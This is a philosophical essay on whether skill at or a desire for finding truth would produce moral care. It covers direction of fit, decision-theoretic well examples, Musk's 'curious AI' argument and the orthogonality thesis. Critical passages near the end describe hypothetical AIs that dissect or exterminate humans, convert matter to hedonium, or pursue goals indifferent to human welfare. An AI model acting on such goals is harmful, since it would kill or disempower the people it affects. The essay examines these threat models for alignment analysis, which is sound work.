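# From truth-seeking to moral care: epistemic properties, motivational properties and the premises that would connect them

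## Epistemic and motivational properties of agents

Metaethics studies what moral judgements are, whether any of them are true and how anyone could know it. Moral psychology studies, among other things, what moves people to act on such judgements. An old question in both fields is whether an agent, meaning anything that acts on what it believes and wants, would come to care what happens to others if it became extremely good at finding out what is true. Plato held something close to the view that it would, at least for the philosopher-kings who rule his ideal city. On J. L. Mackie's reading, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), they can hold unchecked power because their knowledge of the Good will by itself motivate them to pursue it, whatever else they feel inclined to do. Contemporary philosophers reject the claim that moral knowledge would override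 every other motive, but many still think it would motivate to some degree.

The question links two kinds of fact about an agent. An epistemic property concerns how the agent forms, tests and revises its beliefs: how accurate they are, say, or how readily they change when evidence comes in. A motivational property concerns what the agent wants, what it aims at and what moves it. A navigator's skill with charts is epistemic and her wish to reach port before a rival is motivational, and someone who knew all about the skill could not work out the wish from it. ("Truth-seeking" can name either sort of property, a competence at reaching true beliefs or a desire to have them.)

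### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The usual way of marking the difference goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the founding work of the contemporary philosophy of action. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in his basket. The two lists may match, but they relate to the basket in opposite ways. Suppose the shopping list includes butter and the basket holds margarine. The shopper can't fix this by crossing out "butter". But if the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in his record. The detective amends his list while the shopper amends the basket, as Michael Thompson sums it up in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998).

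Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is like the detective's record, in that it is mistaken and ought to change if it does not match the world. A desire is like the shopping list, in that a mismatch leaves it unsatisfied but does not make it mistaken. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) describes believing as regarding a proposition as true, and desiring as regarding a proposition as something to be made true. His example of a man who wants to know the time shows how the two work together. The man looks at his watch because he believes that doing so will tell him the time. If he had the same belief but an aversion to knowing the time, he would avoid looking.

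The contrast between beliefs and desires also applies to lasting traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) distinguishes desires that are active at the moment from standing desires, such as that of a man who wants new skates for two or three months but seldom thinks about them. Kindness is in large part a standing desire that others fare well, and cruelty a standing desire that someone suffer. Accuracy and open-mindedness are lasting traits too, but they concern how well a person's beliefs match the facts across many cases and how willing the person is to revise them. Kind and cruel people can be equally accurate. Accuracy can even help a cruel person, since someone who wants to humiliate a colleague needs to know what the colleague is ashamed of.

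Some traits are both epistemic and motivational. An open-minded person presumably wants, to some extent, to get things right, and curiosity is itself a desire. But the curious person's desire concerns the state of her own beliefs, and she could have it strongly without caring at all how anyone else fares.

### Moral care and what resembles it

Moral care is concern for the good of others for their own sake, which moves the agent to act. *Welfare and Rational Care* (Darwall 2002) contains the core of this idea, that to care for a person is to desire his good for its own sake and not just as a means to something else. The agent may also have other motives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, a father wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would lose sleep otherwise. He still cares for the child, though he would not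 if he wanted only to avoid losing sleep.

Some philosophers think caring involves more than this. On Agnieszka Jaworska's account, which the same entry describes, someone who cares about a person also feels fear when that person is in danger and relief when the danger passes, and tends to notice how the person is doing. Moral care as defined above does not require all of this. A doctor who is too exhausted to feel anything but gets out of bed because a patient is in pain has moral care. Warm feelings that never dispose someone to act are not enough. Moral care "moves the agent to act", but the agent may not always act on it, because a stronger desire can prevail.

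Several things look like moral care but can occur without it. The easiest to confuse with it is cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others think and feel, because people ordinarily use "empathy" for both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* describes empathy as often a fairly neutral way of gathering data about other people's experiences, whereas "sympathy" frequently means a response to their suffering that leads to help. A fraudster can correctly read a widow's loneliness without caring about her, and sharing her feelings would not by itself make him care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empathy describes the link between feeling what another person feels and being concerned for them as contingent, since people overwhelmed by someone else's misery can become occupied with their own distress. Shared feeling is not always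 necessary for concern either, since a detached recognition that someone is suffering may be enough.

Knowing which moral rules exist, or which ones other people accept, is factual knowledge, and an agent can have it without caring about the people the rules protect. A lawyer, for example, can say exactly what a code of conduct forbids and take no interest in those people. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can sincerely believe that they *ought* to help and remain wholly unmoved. Even if nobody can, the motive that comes with the belief might be a wish to do one's duty rather than concern for the person in need.

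Good behaviour does not prove care, because people have many motives for it. The desires that can lead someone to do what she judges right include wanting her neighbours' good opinion and pursuing her own interests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral motivation. A restaurant owner who keeps a clean kitchen to pass inspections protects his customers just as well as one who cares whether they fall ill, and the difference between the two may only become apparent when the inspections stop.

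Wanting to do whatever is right is the motive closest to moral care, but the two are different. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that good people care directly about things like justice and the welfare of those they love. He called it "a fetish or moral vice" to care directly only about doing what one believes to be right, and to care about everything else only because one believes it is right. David Copp replied that a disposition to do the right thing is not fetishistic, and that someone with this motive can also care directly about her family. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir added that a wish to help may arise from a desire to be moral and later work independently of it.

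These replies seriously weaken Smith's verdict on the conscientious person but not his distinction, which matters whenever moral beliefs change. Two people might bring food to a sick neighbour for different reasons. Ann is worried about him, while Ben wants to do what is right and believes that this is it. If a clever but bad argument then persuades them both that helping him is wrong, Ben will stop. Ann may stop too, but she will still want him to eat. Some evidence suggests that the two motives can conflict in practice. The psychologist Daniel Batson distinguishes altruistic motivation, which aims at a particular person's welfare, from moral motivation, which is guided by principles of justice and fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and his colleagues found that people who had come to sympathise with someone tended to give that person a better job or a higher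 priority for medical treatment, against the principles of fairness.

### The contaminated well

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, represents what an agent believes separately from what it wants. The agent's credences are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and its utilities are numbers for how much it wants each outcome. The expected value of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that it will occur.

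Suppose an agent suspects that a village well is contaminated. Warning the villagers costs it 1, in time and trouble, whether or not the suspicion is correct. If the water is contaminated, the warning is worth 10 to an agent who cares about the villagers and 0 to one who does not. Count silence as 0, and write *p* for the agent's credence that the water is contaminated. The expected value of warning is then

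- for the caring agent, 10*p* − 1;
- for the indifferent agent, 0 × *p* − 1, which is −1 whatever *p* may be.

The caring agent warns once its credence exceeds 0.1, while the indifferent agent never warns, even when it is certain. At a credence of 0.9, the expected value of warning is 8 for the caring agent and −1 for the indifferent agent.

If a laboratory test then raises both agents' credence from 0.05 to 0.9, the value of warning rises from −0.5 to 8 for the caring agent, and it warns the villagers. The indifferent agent has learned just as much, but for it the value of warning stays at −1. The caring agent was already concerned for the villagers, and the test gave it a reason to think they were in danger. Someone who had watched only that agent might wrongly conclude that knowledge had made it considerate.

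The same arithmetic shows that conduct may reveal little of an agent's motives. Below a credence of 0.1 both agents keep quiet. If the indifferent agent is paid 2 for every correct warning, its expected value of warning becomes 2*p* − 1, so it also warns above 0.5. If a correct warning has positive value to an agent, the agent warns when *p* exceeds the cost of warning divided by that value. An agent that values a correct warning at 0.5 cares a little but stays silent even when it is certain. For a cruel agent, which values a correct warning at −10, the test lowers the value of warning from −1.5 at a credence of 0.05 to −10 at 0.9.

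An agent's instrumental desires, its desires for things as a means to something else, change with the evidence. If the indifferent agent sells grain and learns that sick villagers buy none, it may begin to want them healthy. In the model, only the utilities of what the agent wants for its own sake stay fixed, and here that is sales. If the agent found other customers, it would lose its interest in the villagers' health.

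The model assumes that beliefs and desires are separate but does not prove it. It gives credence and utility different places in the sum, and some philosophers would object to this arrangement. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends the view in its title and argues that it is compatible with the difference in direction of fit. If the view is correct, evidence about what one has reason to do could change the utilities of 10 and 0 as well as the credence. David Lewis used decision theory to argue against a similar view, claiming that inconsistencies follow if a rational person is motivated to make something true exactly to the extent that she believes it good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of his critics responded by reformulating the thesis, and others doubted whether decision theory formalises the right things. Those doubts would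 also apply to the well example, so it would be a poor argument against anyone who shares them.

Smith tried to replace the metaphor of direction of fit with a description of how beliefs and desires behave. A belief that it is dry outside tends to disappear when its holder perceives rain, while a desire that it be dry tends to survive the perception and dispose its holder to do something about it. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) argue that this account fails whether the perception is a belief or a mere appearance. If it is a belief that it is raining, the account uses the notion of belief to explain belief. If it is a mere appearance, the account gives wrong results, since an experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. They also give counterexamples for desire, such as a football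 fan who stops wanting her team to win as soon as it starts to lose.

Their objections count against direction of fit as an account of what belief and desire *are*. But Sobel and Copp accept that beliefs and desires answer to different norms, and their cases don't make it hard to tell a credence about a well from a concern for the people who drink from it. The metaphor is adequate for sorting clear cases like these. Some followers of David Hume have also used it to argue that no belief ever motivates by itself, but its success in clear cases doesn't show that it can support that conclusion.

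### Why the inference needs a bridging premise

An indifferent agent can know that the well is contaminated, that those who drink from it will fall ill, and that a warning would save them, yet not want to warn them. The want therefore does not follow from the knowledge. It still would not follow if the agent also learned the chemistry of the contaminant, the names of the children, and what the illness feels like from the inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same observation about medicine. A woman's belief that an antibiotic cures an infection may move her to take it if she believes that she has the infection and either wants to be cured or judges that she ought to treat it, but the belief does not seem to move anyone on its own.

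The conclusion follows only if we add a premise, such as that this agent wants the villagers to stay well, or that anyone who knows such things wants to help. This is a bridging premise, a claim needed to get from facts about cognition to a conclusion about motivation. Bridging premises can be true, and they might be generalisations about human psychology or theses about what it is to make a moral judgement. But each needs its own support, which the agent's skill at finding things out does not provide.

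The premises that philosophers have discussed most connect epistemic properties to motivational ones through moral belief. The idea is that a sufficiently knowledgeable agent would discover that it *ought* to warn the villagers, and that this discovery would motivate it to do so. Four theses bear on whether this works. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs. Motivational internalism is the view that, necessarily, anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to some degree to do it. The Humean theory of motivation is the view that a belief never motivates without a desire that the belief did not itself produce.

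Realism alone does not connect knowing a moral fact with being motivated by it, because a realist can consistently hold that some people grasp a moral fact and remain unmoved. The other three theses are hard to hold together, and Smith thought the difficulty central enough to call it "the moral problem". If moral judgements are beliefs, and they motivate whoever makes them, then some beliefs appear to motivate without an independent desire, which the Humean theory rules out. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, notes that each of the three has its opponents. Non-cognitivists take moral judgements to be desire-like attitudes, externalists hold that such judgements motivate only people who have some relevant desire, and anti-Humeans think that some beliefs can motivate by themselves. The dispute is therefore about whether moral judgements differ from ordinary factual beliefs. Believing "The well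 is contaminated" does not move an indifferent agent to act, but judging "I ought to warn them" might.

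## Truth-seeking as a competence and as a desire

"Truth-seeking" can refer to a competence or a desire, and a person can have either without the other. A bored radiologist may read scans very well while wishing to be somewhere else. A retired engineer may spend thirty years and most of his savings trying to find out how the Egyptians moved the pyramid stones, and get nearly everything wrong. The claim that truth-seeking is purely epistemic, with no motive in it, fits the radiologist but not the engineer.

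### Reliability and how to score it

Ernest Sosa, who brought the notion of intellectual virtue into contemporary epistemology, treats it as a competence. In *Knowledge in Perspective* (1991), someone has an intellectual virtue if her nature leads her to mostly reach the truth and avoid error in a certain field of propositions, under certain conditions. Good memory counts, and so does good eyesight, which covers the shapes and colours of nearby things in decent light. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. He counts apt belief as a basic kind of knowledge. Sosa also describes belief as aiming at truth, but in perception this aim can be just a function, like the heart's function of pumping blood, rather than a motive.

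Competence of this sort can be measured. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts, and for yes-or-no questions forecasters now usually write it as

(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. In the example of the well, a laboratory test raised each agent's credence in contamination from 0.05 to 0.9. If the well really is contaminated, a forecast of 0.05 scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, and a forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The caring agent gets 0.01, and so do the indifferent agent and the cruel one that hopes the villagers will drink. The formula contains a forecast and an outcome, and nobody's welfare enters it. A forecast of 0.9 that the next car will be red scores just as well if the car is red.

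One could give more weight to some questions, so that a forecast about an epidemic counts a hundred times as much as one about a car. Welfare would then affect the total, but only because whoever chose the weights already cared about epidemics.

### Wanting to know

Other virtue epistemologists reserve the term "intellectual virtue" for character traits that include a motive. Linda Zagzebski, in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), holds that a virtue combines a characteristic motivation with reliable success in achieving its end. She traces the intellectual virtues to a desire for knowledge, or more broadly for "cognitive contact with reality". Open-mindedness, for example, is a readiness to consider other people's views that comes from this desire and helps to satisfy it. Jason Baehr's *The Inquiring Mind* (2011) gives the motive even more weight. Baehr holds that an intellectual virtue makes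 someone a better person, in an intellectual respect, because it involves a positive attitude to goods such as truth and understanding. The radiologist has no such virtue on either account. The engineer may have one on Baehr's account, but not on Zagzebski's, because he rarely succeeds.

In this second sense, truth-seeking is partly motivational, as curiosity is. Someone who loves truth is already motivated, so the puzzle about how a belief could move anyone to act doesn't arise for her. Her motive differs from moral care only in its object, which is true belief rather than anyone's good.

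Suppose an agent cares only about knowing whether the well is contaminated, and values that knowledge at 10. It will pay 2 for the laboratory test. Once it has the result, warning the villagers has a value of −1, because the warning costs 1 and brings the agent nothing. If the agent also wants to know how fast the contaminant makes people ill, and values that knowledge at 3, the value of warning falls to −4, because people who stop drinking no longer provide data.

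Zagzebski regards the intellectual virtues as forms of moral virtue, so she would object to a sharp line here. But people can have a lot of one moral virtue and little of another, as with courage and generosity. A more promising overlap is the desire for *other people* to know the truth. A teacher who wants her pupils to understand fractions for the pupils' own sake already has some moral care because she is concerned for them, while a mathematician who wants to understand fractions better herself need not have that concern.

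### Finding out and telling

Bernard Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) distinguishes accuracy, which is taking care to acquire true beliefs, from sincerity, which is saying what one actually believes. A person can have the first without the second, though people easily assume that whoever seeks the truth will also tell it. A good spy, for example, needs a great deal of accuracy but must often be insincere. People can also keep the truth to themselves without wishing to deceive anyone. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, discovered several of the basic laws of electricity but never published them. James Clerk Maxwell edited the papers in 1879, almost seventy years after Cavendish died.

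The Brier score does give a forecaster one reason to be candid. If her credence is *p* and she announces *q*, the score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. At a credence of 0.9 she expects 0.09 if she announces 0.9, and 0.25 if she announces 0.5. But this is a reason to be candid with whoever keeps the score, and only when she has nothing else at stake. If she sells bottled water and would rather the villagers learned nothing until she has stocked up, she can give the scorer her honest number and tell the villagers that the well is fine.

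Doctors in the Tuskegee syphilis study harmed their subjects and lied to them to gain knowledge. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, and about 200 who did not, to learn how the disease progresses untreated. James Jones tells the story in *Bad Blood* (1981). The doctors told the men they had "bad blood" and described painful diagnostic spinal taps as a special free treatment. They offered to pay for burials to secure autopsies. Penicillin became the standard treatment for syphilis during the 1940s, but the investigators kept it from the men. The study ended only after Peter Buxtun, who had worked for the service and complained internally for years, took the story to the press.

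Curiosity was only one of the motives behind the Tuskegee syphilis study. The investigators also had careers to think of, racial prejudice shaped the whole project, and some of them believed that the results would benefit public health. The study was not good science either, since many of the men got some treatment elsewhere. Concern for the men was the ordinary reason to offer them penicillin, but the wish to know how untreated syphilis develops gave the doctors a reason to withhold it, because treatment would have spoiled the data.

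### Whether love of truth brings care with it

Several philosophers have thought that a genuine love of truth cannot be so separate from care for others. The oldest argument for this is the unity of the virtues, which Aristotle defends in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argues that being fully brave or generous requires the practical wisdom to judge what each situation calls for, and that practical wisdom requires a good character, because a bad one distorts a person's view of what is worth pursuing. Since every virtue depends on the same practical wisdom, anyone who has one virtue completely has them all. If love of truth is a virtue, then someone who had it completely would also be kind and just, and would know when an answer is not worth the harm it causes other people.

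Aristotle did not extend the unity of the virtues to people who are merely good at finding things out, or devoted to it. He distinguishes practical wisdom from theoretical wisdom, and reports that people call Anaxagoras and Thales wise only in the theoretical sense, because they knew remarkable and difficult things but did not look for human goods. The thesis has a further problem as a route to moral care, because we would have to know that an agent is kind before we could say that it has the complete virtue. If an agent has an intense desire for truth and no kindness, the unity of the virtues implies that its love of truth is defective, but not that the desire is any weaker.

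Bertrand Russell suggested a different connection at the end of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). An inquirer has to set aside what she would like to be true and give evidence the same weight whoever it favours. Russell thought this impartiality was "the very same quality of mind which, in action, is justice", and which as an emotion is universal love. His suggestion has some plausibility. An astronomer who has learned to distrust results she hoped for may well begin to distrust arguments that favour her own family or country. If she already wants her own children to eat, she may ask why a stranger's hunger should count for less, and find she has no good answer.

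But impartiality only rules out favourites. An agent that assigns a value of 0 to everyone's welfare is impartial, and the indifferent agent in the example of the well does this if it also has no concern for itself. Russell's argument therefore works best as an account of how concern spreads. It requires someone who already cares about a few people and who applies the impartiality of scientific work to questions about what to want, which many careful scientists don't do.

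C. S. Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, claimed something stronger, that selfish people cannot be fully logical. In "The Doctrine of Chances" (1878) he imagines a man who must draw a single card. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. He can draw from a pack with 25 red cards and one black, or from a pack with 25 black and one red. Obviously he should choose the mostly red pack, but Peirce found it hard to say why. He understood probability as how often a kind of inference succeeds in the long run, and a single draw has no long run. Even a lifetime contains only finitely many inferences. Peirce concluded that logic is "rooted in the social principle", because the man has a reason for his choice only if he identifies with an unlimited community of reasoners, so that its successes matter to him as his own would.

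Peirce's argument is ingenious, but it depends on his theory of probability. If probabilities can be degrees of belief, as in the first section's model, the man can have a credence of 25/26, or about 0.96, that this one draw from the mostly red pack will be red. Even a thoroughly selfish man would then have good reason to choose that pack. And even if Peirce is right about probability, he derives only an interest in other people's reasoning turning out well, which is less than concern for the people themselves.

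A more practical argument is that inquirers need one another. John Hardwig's "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for the whole experiment alone. Williams makes a similar point with an imaginary early society, in which people learn from one another because each has been in places where the others have not. Such a society needs its members to be accurate and sincere. Williams adds that people who value sincerity only for its benefits won't be reliably sincere, since each will sometimes gain by lying while the rest tell the truth.

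A truth-lover who depends on others for knowledge has good reason to keep her colleagues healthy, honest and willing to talk to her. But she has a similar reason to look after a telescope, and cooperating out of self-interest is not yet moral care. Her reason also applies only to people who know something she could use, which leaves out infants and most of the villagers at the well. It weakens as she gets better at finding things out by herself, and the original question was about an agent that became extremely good at this.

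### Musk's argument from curiosity

Elon Musk has argued, without mentioning virtue, that an AI's desire for truth could keep humans safe. In April 2023 he announced plans for an AI that would seek the truth as far as possible. He said an AI that cares about understanding the universe is "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe" (quoted in Inquirer Technology, *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI*, 2023). When he presented his new company, xAI, that July, he added that humanity is probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together (Rachel Shin, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, 2023).

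He gave his fullest version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said that an AI that got rid of humanity would gain very little, perhaps a slightly larger number of identical robots, and would lose all the information from watching humans develop. He repeated the argument in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October 2026. According to an edited Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that a curious AI would naturally regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution, and that a human society spreading to other planets would hold far more information for it than a dead universe.

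The argument has real attractions. It requires no moral truths and no theory of how moral beliefs motivate, and it avoids the question of whose morality engineers should build in, which was one of Musk's reasons for preferring it. It also correctly relies on a desire rather than on a competence. Musk doesn't present it as a proof. He told Patel that he was talking about probabilities, and that an AI might not adhere to the mission he gave it. Still, to reach the conclusion that such an AI would let humanity live and prosper, he needs all of the following:

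1. The AI ends up wanting to understand the universe, and nothing it wants more gets in the way.
2. Wanting to understand the universe involves wanting its most interesting parts to go on existing.
3. Humans are more interesting than anything the AI could make or do with the same resources.
4. They stay that way.
5. The best way to study them is to leave them alive, free and well.

Musk's comparisons with rocks and asteroids do little to support the third of these premises, since rocks are not the only alternative to humans. Patel objected that an AI could turn the Earth into something more interesting than us. Musk answered that many copies of one robot would be dull, but Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that the robots need not be copies. Mowshowitz also said that understanding the universe and finding it interesting are different goals.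 An AI that wants to know where humanity will go could settle the question most easily by making sure that humanity goes nowhere.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) had already attacked the later steps. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to less pleasant experiments. Leaving a society intact may be an inefficient way to study it, since the AI could dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles and run simulations from then on.

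A standard measure of information shows the same problem. If an observer gives an event a probability of one half, finding out whether it happened yields one bit of information. If the observer gives it a probability of 0.9, the expected yield is only about 0.47 bits. A trial in which each patient has an even chance of recovering is therefore more informative per patient than one in which nine out of ten recover, and it yields one bit whether a given patient lives or dies. A result the observer can predict with certainty yields nothing, but a fair coin yields one bit per toss, however many times it is tossed. A curious agent need not value information in this crude form, but Alexander suspected that most formal definitions of curiosity would be best satisfied by something people would find very boring, such as random noise.

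Alexander was also sceptical that engineers could produce the right kind of curiosity. Training rewards behaviour, and several different desires may produce the same behaviour during training. For example, an AI that explores jungles and distant moons might do so because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, which would leave no atoms there to locate. He recommended building an AI that follows orders, because its makers could still tell it to stop.

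Some of this criticism is as speculative as the argument being criticised. Alexander predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator, but nobody knows whether it would. He also assumed that the AI would pursue its curiosity to the limit and want nothing else. But Musk asked for a *maximally* curious AI, and if other desires held its curiosity in check, it would be safe because of those desires. Musk's argument also depends on every premise on the list, so it fails if any one of them is false.

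Part of the argument's appeal comes from switching between the two senses of truth-seeking. When Patel asked how xAI would keep its model truth-seeking, Musk talked about competence, saying that a rocket blows up if its designer gets the physics wrong. Patel objected that physicists under the Nazis and the Soviets had also got the physics right. Musk replied that a scientist trapped in a system need not believe in it, and cited Wernher von Braun, who according to Musk had only wanted to go to the moon. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun for about two weeks in 1944, but he went on to help complete the V-2 rocket. Concentration camp prisoners assembled it underground, and thousands of them died. If von Braun was as single-minded about space as Musk thinks, he is a good example of someone whose curiosity did nothing for the people around him. Patel also asked whether an AI could be right about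 physics and still lie to us, which is Williams's distinction between accuracy and sincerity. Musk answered only that it would have to know what is physically real.

虎嗅网 reports that in the Isaacson interview Musk compared our future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom people watch from a distance and mostly leave alone. Primatologists curious about chimpanzees spent decades watching them in the forests of Tanzania. Medical researchers were also curious about chimpanzees, because they resemble us so closely, but kept them in cages and infected them with hepatitis. Someone who cares about chimpanzees would rather they were watched in the forest than kept in cages, but curiosity alone is no reason to prefer that.

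Musk himself seems to want more from AI than curiosity. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that people should make sure AI has the right values, cares about humans and wants them to be happy and to flourish, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him as saying in December that he would like to "imbue AI with those values", meaning freedom of thought and action. An AI that wanted humans to flourish for their own sake would have moral care, and that care would not lessen if it found them boring.

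## The argument from greater knowledge to moral care, premise by premise

Musk's argument from curiosity makes no use of moral truths, but the more traditional argument depends on them. It treats truth-seeking as a competence. The idea is that an agent good enough at finding things out would discover what it ought to do, much as it would discover what is in the well, and would then do it. In full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

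1. *Existence.* There are moral truths, and they bind every agent, whatever it happens to want.
2. *Access.* A sufficiently capable truth-seeker would come to believe the moral truths that bind it.
3. *Motivation.* An agent that believes it morally ought to do something is motivated to some degree to do it.
4. *Strength.* This motivation prevails over the agent's other motives.
5. *Content.* The moral truths require every agent to care about others for their own sake.
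6. *Conclusion.* A sufficiently capable truth-seeker cares about others for their own sake.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion can't be false if all its premises are true. The existence and content premises imply that any sufficiently capable truth-seeker ought to care about the villagers who drink from the well. The access premise implies that the agent believes this. By the motivation premise, the belief moves it to some degree to care about them, and by the strength premise, none of its other desires prevents it from doing so, so it cares about them.

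The last step has a problem. A stepfather may be convinced that he ought to love his wife's son, and want to love him more than he wants anything else, yet feel only a sense of duty. For the argument to be valid, "prevails" has to mean that the agent becomes what it believes it ought to be, not just that it tries to. The content premise could instead require only that agents help others, since an agent can usually just decide to help. But then the argument would show only that capable truth-seekers help people. They might do so because they think it is right, as Ben did when he brought his neighbour food.

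### Five agents without moral care

Each agent in the table satisfies four of the premises, fails the remaining one and lacks moral care. They all know the well is contaminated.

| Premise that fails | The agent | What happens at the well |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A truth-seeker in a world without moral truths | It correctly concludes that nobody owes the villagers a warning, and keeps quiet. |
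| Access | A brilliant reasoner that never reaches the moral truths | It works out the chemistry but never concludes that it ought to warn anyone. |
| Motivation | An amoralist | It believes that it ought to warn the villagers and has no wish to. |
| Strength | An agent whose moral motive is always the weaker one | It wants a little to warn them, and always wants something else more. |
| Content | A follower of a true morality that forbids interference and requires nothing else | It would never poison a well, and it lets the villagers drink. |

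The other premises still hold in the first case, where there are no moral truths to believe, because they hold as conditionals. If there had been a moral truth requiring care, this agent would have found it and followed it. The agent lacks moral beliefs because it is good at avoiding false ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) illustrates this in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* with the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. A more intelligent agent can consider this claim as well as we can, but is less likely to accept it. The same would be true of "killing all humans is bad" if no moral claims were true.

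The brilliant reasoner may lack some faculty that people use to recognise moral truths, or it may never consider the question. It can still know a great deal *about* morality. Häggström discusses an AI, imagined by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, that wants only to win at the board game Go. He thinks this AI could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, but would not care. The belief that an act breaks a certain code is an ordinary factual belief, whereas the access premise requires the agent to believe that it *ought* not to do the act.

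Internalists think that an amoralist is impossible, but they accept that a motive can lose to a stronger one. An agent that values doing its duty at 0.5 will not warn the villagers if that means giving up something it values at 1. Moral care can sometimes lose too, but a motive that always loses never moves the agent to act, so it does not amount to moral care.

The strength premise is therefore vague about how often the moral motive must outweigh the agent's other motives. An agent may count as caring if this happens fairly often, but the villagers need it to happen on the day the well is contaminated. Greater capability could make that less likely. An agent that values doing its duty at 5 will warn the villagers if it loses only 1 by doing so. If the same agent becomes clever enough to make 1,000 from the land once they are gone, warning them has a net value to it of −996, even though its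 moral motive is as strong as before.

The content premise would fail in a more disturbing way if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism rather than non-interference. Häggström discusses this case, which comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to hedonistic utilitarianism, all that matters is the total of pleasure minus suffering. An agent that followed it would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are nowhere near that arrangement, so the agent would kill us all. If it were bound to do what is morally best, it would have no reason to accept the compromise Bostrom suggested, in which people would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would become hedonium. The people now alive would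 matter to the agent only as places where pleasure might occur, even if someone might call it caring because it would produce an enormous amount of pleasure.

The five cases show that dropping any one premise makes the argument invalid, though a different argument might still reach the same conclusion.

### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known denial of the conclusion is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent could in principle combine "more or less any level of intelligence" with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. One of his examples is a highly intelligent agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

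The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also says the thesis is about what is logically possible. The five-premise argument is about *every* sufficiently capable truth-seeker, so a single possible agent that is capable and uncaring would refute it. But the orthogonality thesis could be true even if nearly all capable agents were kind, because uncaring ones could be possible but very rare, like tossing a hundred heads in a row.

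Bostrom gives several reasons, bearing on different premises, why intelligence need not bring moral motives with it. If Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate, the motivation premise fails for any agent without a suitable desire. Bostrom also gives reasons that do not depend on Hume. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce, which would make the strength premise false. It might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that are supposed to motivate, which would make the access premise false. Or its constitution might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires. He adds that even if moral facts moved everyone who fully understood them, an agent could be flawless at choosing means to its ends and still lack a faculty needed to understand those facts. All of these reasons are compatible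 with the existence and content premises.

A defender of the argument could object that an agent that plans superbly but is blind to a whole class of truths is not an extremely good truth-seeker, so Bostrom is describing a different kind of agent. Müller and Cannon made a related objection in 2021, which Häggström's paper answers. They pointed out that Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Ethics is presumably such a domain, they argued, so a superintelligence would reason about ethics much better than we do, see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and adopt a better goal.

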